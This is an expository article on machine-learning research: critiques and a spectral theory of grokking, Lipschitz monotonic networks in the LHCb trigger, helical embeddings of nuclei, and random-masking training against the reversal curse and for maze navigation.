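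Chou and colleagues are much more critical of the MNIST result. They examined the *Omnigrok* version, which uses the same setup as the 2022 experiment, with 1,000 images and enlarged initial weights. At each stage of training, they fitted a new readout to the network's representation. Before the late rise in test accuracy, this readout's accuracy fell and the critical dimension grew, so the representation was getting worse. Test accuracy ended at only about 80%. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. They conclude that the setup had produced a poorly adjusted readout on top of a degrading representation. The MNIST result therefore gives little support to the idea that the slow discovery of structure seen in arithmetic also occurs in image recognition.

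### Weight decay as the clock

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Pracher, de Jong and colleagues provided equations for the delay, which the 2022 theory lacked. They explained why a network keeps learning after it answers every training example correctly. When training minimizes squared error, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, and the remaining error continues to change the features.

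They describe the features with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. An eigenvalue Λ of this matrix measures how readily training can change the outputs in a particular pattern. The theory covers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D, for some fixed D. If the kernel stays constant, the share of a target pattern that remains unlearned is

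Dλ ÷ (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is weight decay in suitable units. With D = 2, a pattern with Λ = 98λ keeps an error of 2%, and one with Λ = 2λ keeps an error of 50%. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

That result is a theorem. The next step is an approximation that follows a single wave pattern in modular addition and assumes that it hardly mixes with others. If y is the size of the pattern in the target and a measures how strongly the remaining error builds matching features, then

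dΛ/dt = 2λ · (ay ÷ (Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the remaining error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. Because 2λ multiplies both, weaker weight decay slows the whole process. The number of steps to generalization is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. Too much weight decay prevents generalization, because Λ levels off before it is large enough to correct the answers to unseen sums.

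To test this, they trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. When weight decay was weak, the learning rate needed to generalize in time was roughly inversely proportional to it. Another 1,890 transformers showed a similar threshold, though transformers do not satisfy the theorem's scaling condition. Those that generalized typically passed 80% accuracy on unseen sums after about 0.92/(ηλ) steps.

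These maps resemble those of 2022, but Pracher and colleagues count a run as grokking if both accuracies end above 90%, however short the delay. Their maps therefore have no comprehension phase. They also used one learning rate for the whole network, so the sweeps do not test the race.

The match with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks. Pracher and colleagues inferred the feature strengths used in the main fitted curve from the border itself. With the fitted values, Λ grows by only 0.03% before the network generalizes, and they caution that the fit does not determine how much the features really grow. The timing does not distinguish the theory from others either, since *Omnigrok* also derived a delay inversely proportional to weight decay. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that linear models with fixed features can show the same 1/(ηλ) timing, and they cite a 2026 proof by Xu, Vardi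 and Safran that one such model, ridge regression, can grok.

An intervention gives better evidence that features matter. During the first 3,000 steps of training on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues pushed the kernels of 40 networks towards the kernel of an already trained one, then removed the push. These networks passed 50% accuracy on unseen sums after about 13,500 steps on average. Their 40 matched controls, which had the same data and initial weights but no push, took about 20,200. Better features early in training thus brought generalization forward by a third, as one would also expect from the 2022 account.

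The two accounts differ over why good features take so long to form. In the 2022 version, the embeddings fall behind because the decoder learns too fast. In the spectral theory, the pace depends on weight decay throughout the network. This mechanism stops without weight decay, so it cannot explain the OpenAI division run.

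## Nolte's work on monotonic networks, nuclear physics and token order

In the grokking experiments, useful structure did not always form during training. For the LHCb trigger, Nolte and two MIT colleagues wanted a property that training could not undo, so they built it into the network's design.

### A guarantee that the output never falls

A network is monotonic in an input if its output never falls when that input rises and the others stay the same. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) achieved this by capping how fast the output can change, then adding a term that rises with that input.

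The cap is a Lipschitz bound. A network g has the bound λ if, for any two sets of inputs x and y,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ(|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …)

With λ = 1, raising one input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1, up or down. The slope in each input therefore lies between −1 and 1. Now add the first input to the output:

f(x) = g(x) + x₁

This raises every slope in x₁ by 1. Slopes that ranged from −1 to 1 now range from 0 to 2, so f can level off as x₁ rises but cannot fall. For a general bound λ, the extra term is λx₁, and each input the guarantee must cover gets its own term.

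The bound comes from limits on the weights. Suppose one value in a network feeds three values in the next layer, with weights of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5. Their absolute values add up to 2, so a change of 0.1 in the first value can cause changes totalling 0.2 in the next layer. Halving the three weights removes this amplification. The training procedure scales weights down whenever the sum of their absolute values exceeds the layer's cap, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. In a network with D layers, each cap is the D-th root of λ, so the caps multiply to λ.

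The nonlinear steps between layers also matter, because f can level off only where g has a slope of exactly −λ, the steepest fall that the bound allows. The most common nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero, which reduces the slope so much that a network with λ = 1 cannot even reproduce the function |x|. Kitouni and colleagues instead sort the values within groups, which does not shrink them.

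The design also works outside physics. Nolte and colleagues tested it on six public datasets. It performed about as well as earlier monotonic methods or better, often with far fewer weights. In predicting whether offenders would reoffend, a network with 37 weights was 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.8% for a competing network with 23,112.

### Monotonic networks in the LHCb trigger

A particle containing a beauty quark typically travels about a centimetre before it decays, and its decay products carry a lot of momentum at right angles to the beam. The trigger uses both signs to select candidates. In the simulated training data, however, the most displaced candidates are mostly background, such as particles produced when others strike the detector material, so an ordinary network learns to reject them.

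Physicists especially want to keep these candidates, because an undiscovered long-lived particle could look the same and the trigger discards rejected collisions for good. They can't train a network on every kind of particle that might exist, but they can require that its score never fall as displacement or momentum rises. Decision trees can also meet this requirement, but their scores change in jumps, which complicates later measurements of momentum. The network had a smooth score and ran four times as fast as the trees it replaced. In exchange, LHCb accepted losing a few percent of overall efficiency, the share of wanted decays that the trigger keeps.

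LHCb adopted the networks for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. In early simulations, Albrecht and colleagues kept about 80% of one type of beauty decay at high transverse momentum, even with half the planned output rate. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the networks perform better than the decision trees of Run 2. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023), Delaney, Schulte and colleagues found that the network kept more highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size. Its efficiency still dipped at the largest displacements, because LHCb imposes monotonicity on only some inputs and the others can look more like background.

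The guarantee also does not directly cover lifetime, which is not an input. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) show in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* that networks can learn to penalize genuine long lifetimes from the background they are trained on. The average number of visible collisions each time the proton bunches cross rose from 1.1 in earlier runs to 5.3 in Run 3, so the trigger now more often combines tracks from separate collisions into a false decay with a long apparent lifetime. In simulated decays with lifetimes above 4 picoseconds, the efficiency of the two-track network fell by about 2.5 percentage points per additional picosecond. A training penalty for dependence on lifetime reduced the fall to 1.1 points. For the three-track network, it reduced the fall from 2.2 points to 0.7.

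The latest figures come from *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes two networks that identify muons and electrons in the trigger's first stage. Both use the Lipschitz bound without the added monotonic term. Each has about 500 weights and takes less than 1% of the processing time. At the same rate of false identifications, the muon network keeps up to 1.3 times as many muons as the previous method. The electron network keeps 1.04 to 1.5 times as many electrons as the previous method above a momentum of 6 GeV. Below 6 GeV, it keeps 69% of electrons, compared with 12% for the previous method. These numbers come from simulation, although both networks run in the real trigger.

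The bound contributed nothing to that gain, since otherwise identical networks without it did equally well under normal conditions. It helped only under large distortions. When Casais Vidal and colleagues shifted two muon detector stations by 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the bounded network kept 83% of muons and the unbounded one kept 75%. The bound is mainly a precaution, because LHCb does not expect shifts that large.

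### A helix of protons and neutrons

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni and colleagues tried to extract knowledge from a network, whereas with the trigger, physicists put knowledge into one. They trained networks on data for 3,363 nuclei, each identified by its numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N). As in modular addition, the networks received these numbers as bare symbols with trainable embeddings. The networks learned to predict up to ten quantities, above all the binding energy, which is the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate protons and neutrons.

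Physicists have long estimated this energy by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = Z + N, the formula is

E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + pairing

The volume term, a_V·A, grows with the size of the nucleus. The next three terms subtract energy for particles at the surface, repulsion between protons, and unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term adds energy when Z and N are both even and subtracts it when both are odd. The formula doesn't account for the extra stability of nuclei with "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 and 82. In the later shell model, these nuclei are more stable because their protons or neutrons fill a shell.

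The embeddings' first three principal components formed a helix, with the numbers in order along its axis. Kitouni and colleagues argue that this shape suits the problem. Binding energy grows steadily with Z and N, which the network can represent by distance along the axis. For any fixed N, the binding energy per particle also peaks at one value of Z and falls smoothly on either side, which the network can represent by position around the circle. The helix appeared only in networks that learned binding energy. But a network trained without weight decay performed comparably with its numbers along a continuous curve that was not a helix, so the helix isn't essential.

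Networks with better-ordered embeddings and a clearer split between even and odd numbers made smaller errors on nuclei outside their training data. All the networks fitted their training data closely. But they were trained on different shares of the data, from 10% to 90%, and more data could improve both the order and the predictions.

### Testing the components and the physics

Principal component analysis sometimes produces wave patterns from data that contain no waves. To check that their components mattered, Kitouni and colleagues repeated the 2022 test from modular addition, running the network with only the first few components at a given layer. The network kept most of its accuracy on binding energy. They also argue that the patterns do not look like artefacts. False waves tend to have one frequency per component, with the slowest waves accounting for the most variation, whereas these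 components included features such as the even–odd split.

Neither check shows whether the network uses the helical shape itself. To test this, the researchers ran a third experiment in which they fitted a helix to the embeddings, changed its dimensions and fed the altered points back into the network. Lengthening the helix raised the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount, as a larger volume term would. Widening it sharpened the peak around the most stable Z, as a larger penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons would.

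This is the paper's best evidence that the geometry contributes to the network's predictions, but it covers only medium-sized nuclei. The cleanest helix also came from a network trained on the liquid-drop formula rather than nuclear data. Kitouni and colleagues conclude that they have fully described the network's method, but concede in an appendix that "the full picture is not completely clear yet".

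They then compared the principal components of the last hidden layer with known terms from nuclear theory, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two patterns line up. One component resembled the volume term, another the pairing term, and a third the shell correction, with its step-like pattern of magic numbers.

One objection is that they could match features only to terms physicists already had. With many components and about ten candidate terms, some resemblance is likely by chance, and any feature that rises steadily with Z and N will look like the volume term. They report no comparison with untrained networks or random patterns. The dataset also includes estimates extrapolated from trends among known nuclei, so physicists may have introduced some of the regularity. The shell match is harder to dismiss, because a staircase is a distinctive shape and nobody gave the network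 the magic numbers.

Kitouni and colleagues chose nuclear physics partly because they could check their results against known theory. Recovering that theory is a reasonable test of the method, but finding something new is harder, and their attempt to do so had mixed results. They used an automated search to find formulas for two of the network's features and combined them into a new expression for binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the basic liquid-drop formula, which lacks shell corrections. However, the new expression includes a sine term that mixes N and Z, and they accept that it is harder to interpret.

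### The factorization curse

At Meta, Nolte worked on the reversal curse, in which a language model has learned a fact but cannot recall it from the other direction. A model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from March 2024, when GPT-4 could produce the line that follows a given line of the US national anthem but got the preceding line wrong.

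Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, attribute the problem to the order in which models learn to predict tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up a text. Take a text of two tokens, x₁ = Paris and x₂ = France. Its probability factorizes in two ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁) = p(x₂)·p(x₁|x₂)

Here p(x₂|x₁) is the probability of France given Paris. Left-to-right training teaches the model p(x₁) and p(x₂|x₁). In principle these determine p(x₁|x₂), but the model does not compute it from them. When it must predict Paris from France, it makes a separate prediction that training never corrected. A model has the factorization curse if the probability it gives a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens.

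Training on reversed text as well can help a model recall facts backward, but reversing every word also scrambles names, turning "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". In a test with made-up names, Golovneva and colleagues found that word reversal gave 95.8% backward accuracy for two-word names and 2% for five-word names. Keeping the words of each name in order gave 100% for both. On synthetic biographies, this method recovered 99% of full names from all the other details but none from a birth date alone, because the reversed biographies put the name after all the other details and the model had learned to link it to them jointly.

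Nolte and his coauthors changed the training objective instead. They hid a random selection of tokens and trained the model to predict them from the visible ones. The share of hidden tokens was itself random, anywhere from none to all. For two tokens, training maximizes

½[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂)] + ½[log p(x₁|x₂) + log p(x₂|x₁)]

so the model practises both directions. Earlier masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share, often 15%. They may never have to predict a whole name at once, and they get little practice at writing from almost no context.

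| Task | Left-to-right, forward | Left-to-right, backward | Random masking, forward | Random masking, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key–value pairs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic biographies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| WikiReversal | 14% | 4.3% | 11% | 7.9% |

In the key–value task, the model must give a value from its key, or the reverse. In the backward biography task, it must give a name from only a birth date, which reversed training had failed to teach. Random masking helped least on WikiReversal, the most realistic of the three, which Kitouni and colleagues built from Wikipedia passages. It nearly doubled backward recall but left it below 8%, and forward recall was worse than with left-to-right training. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that the harder objective needs larger models.

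Masking helped much more in a version of WikiReversal where the training set could contain the reverse of a test question. The masked model scored 66% on forward questions and 46% on backward ones, compared with 28% and 6.2% for left-to-right training. The masked model could therefore answer the reverse of a question it had seen in training, even though it rarely recovered a fact backwards from a passage.

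Backward recall also came late. On the biographies, it was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward recall had levelled off. On WikiReversal, both forward and backward recall were still rising after 300,000 steps. Kitouni and colleagues call this delayed generalization, and suggest that the right combination of hidden and visible tokens may occur too rarely in training. That cause would differ from those proposed for grokking in arithmetic, where the delay occurs even when the network is trained repeatedly on the same complete sums.

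### Mazes and larger models

The training objective also affects planning. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte and colleagues trained transformers with 8 million weights to write out the shortest path through a maze. After training on 100,000 mazes, the model trained with random masking solved every new maze on a 20 × 20 grid, while the one trained left to right solved 20.6%. On 30 × 30 grids, they solved 93.8% and 18.8%, respectively.

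During left-to-right training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can often find the next step without planning the rest. Random masking hides longer stretches, which the model must work out together. On a second set of 30 × 30 mazes, the masked model scored 85.5%. In an earlier study, a left-to-right model with 175 million weights scored 70.2% after also training on records of a search algorithm solving the mazes.

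Numerical precision mattered as well as the objective. On the first set of 30 × 30 mazes, the masked model reached only 40% until Nolte and colleagues increased the precision with which it tracked token positions. On 10 × 10 mazes, the left-to-right model learned faster at first, then stalled below 50%.

Masked diffusion models also train with random masking, learning to generate text by filling in hidden tokens. Nolte later co-wrote the 2025 paper on entropy-bounded unmasking, which makes such models faster. The largest masked model in the recall and maze experiments had about 109 million weights, far fewer than a current commercial language model, so the experiments do not show how much of the reversal curse random masking would remove at commercial scale.
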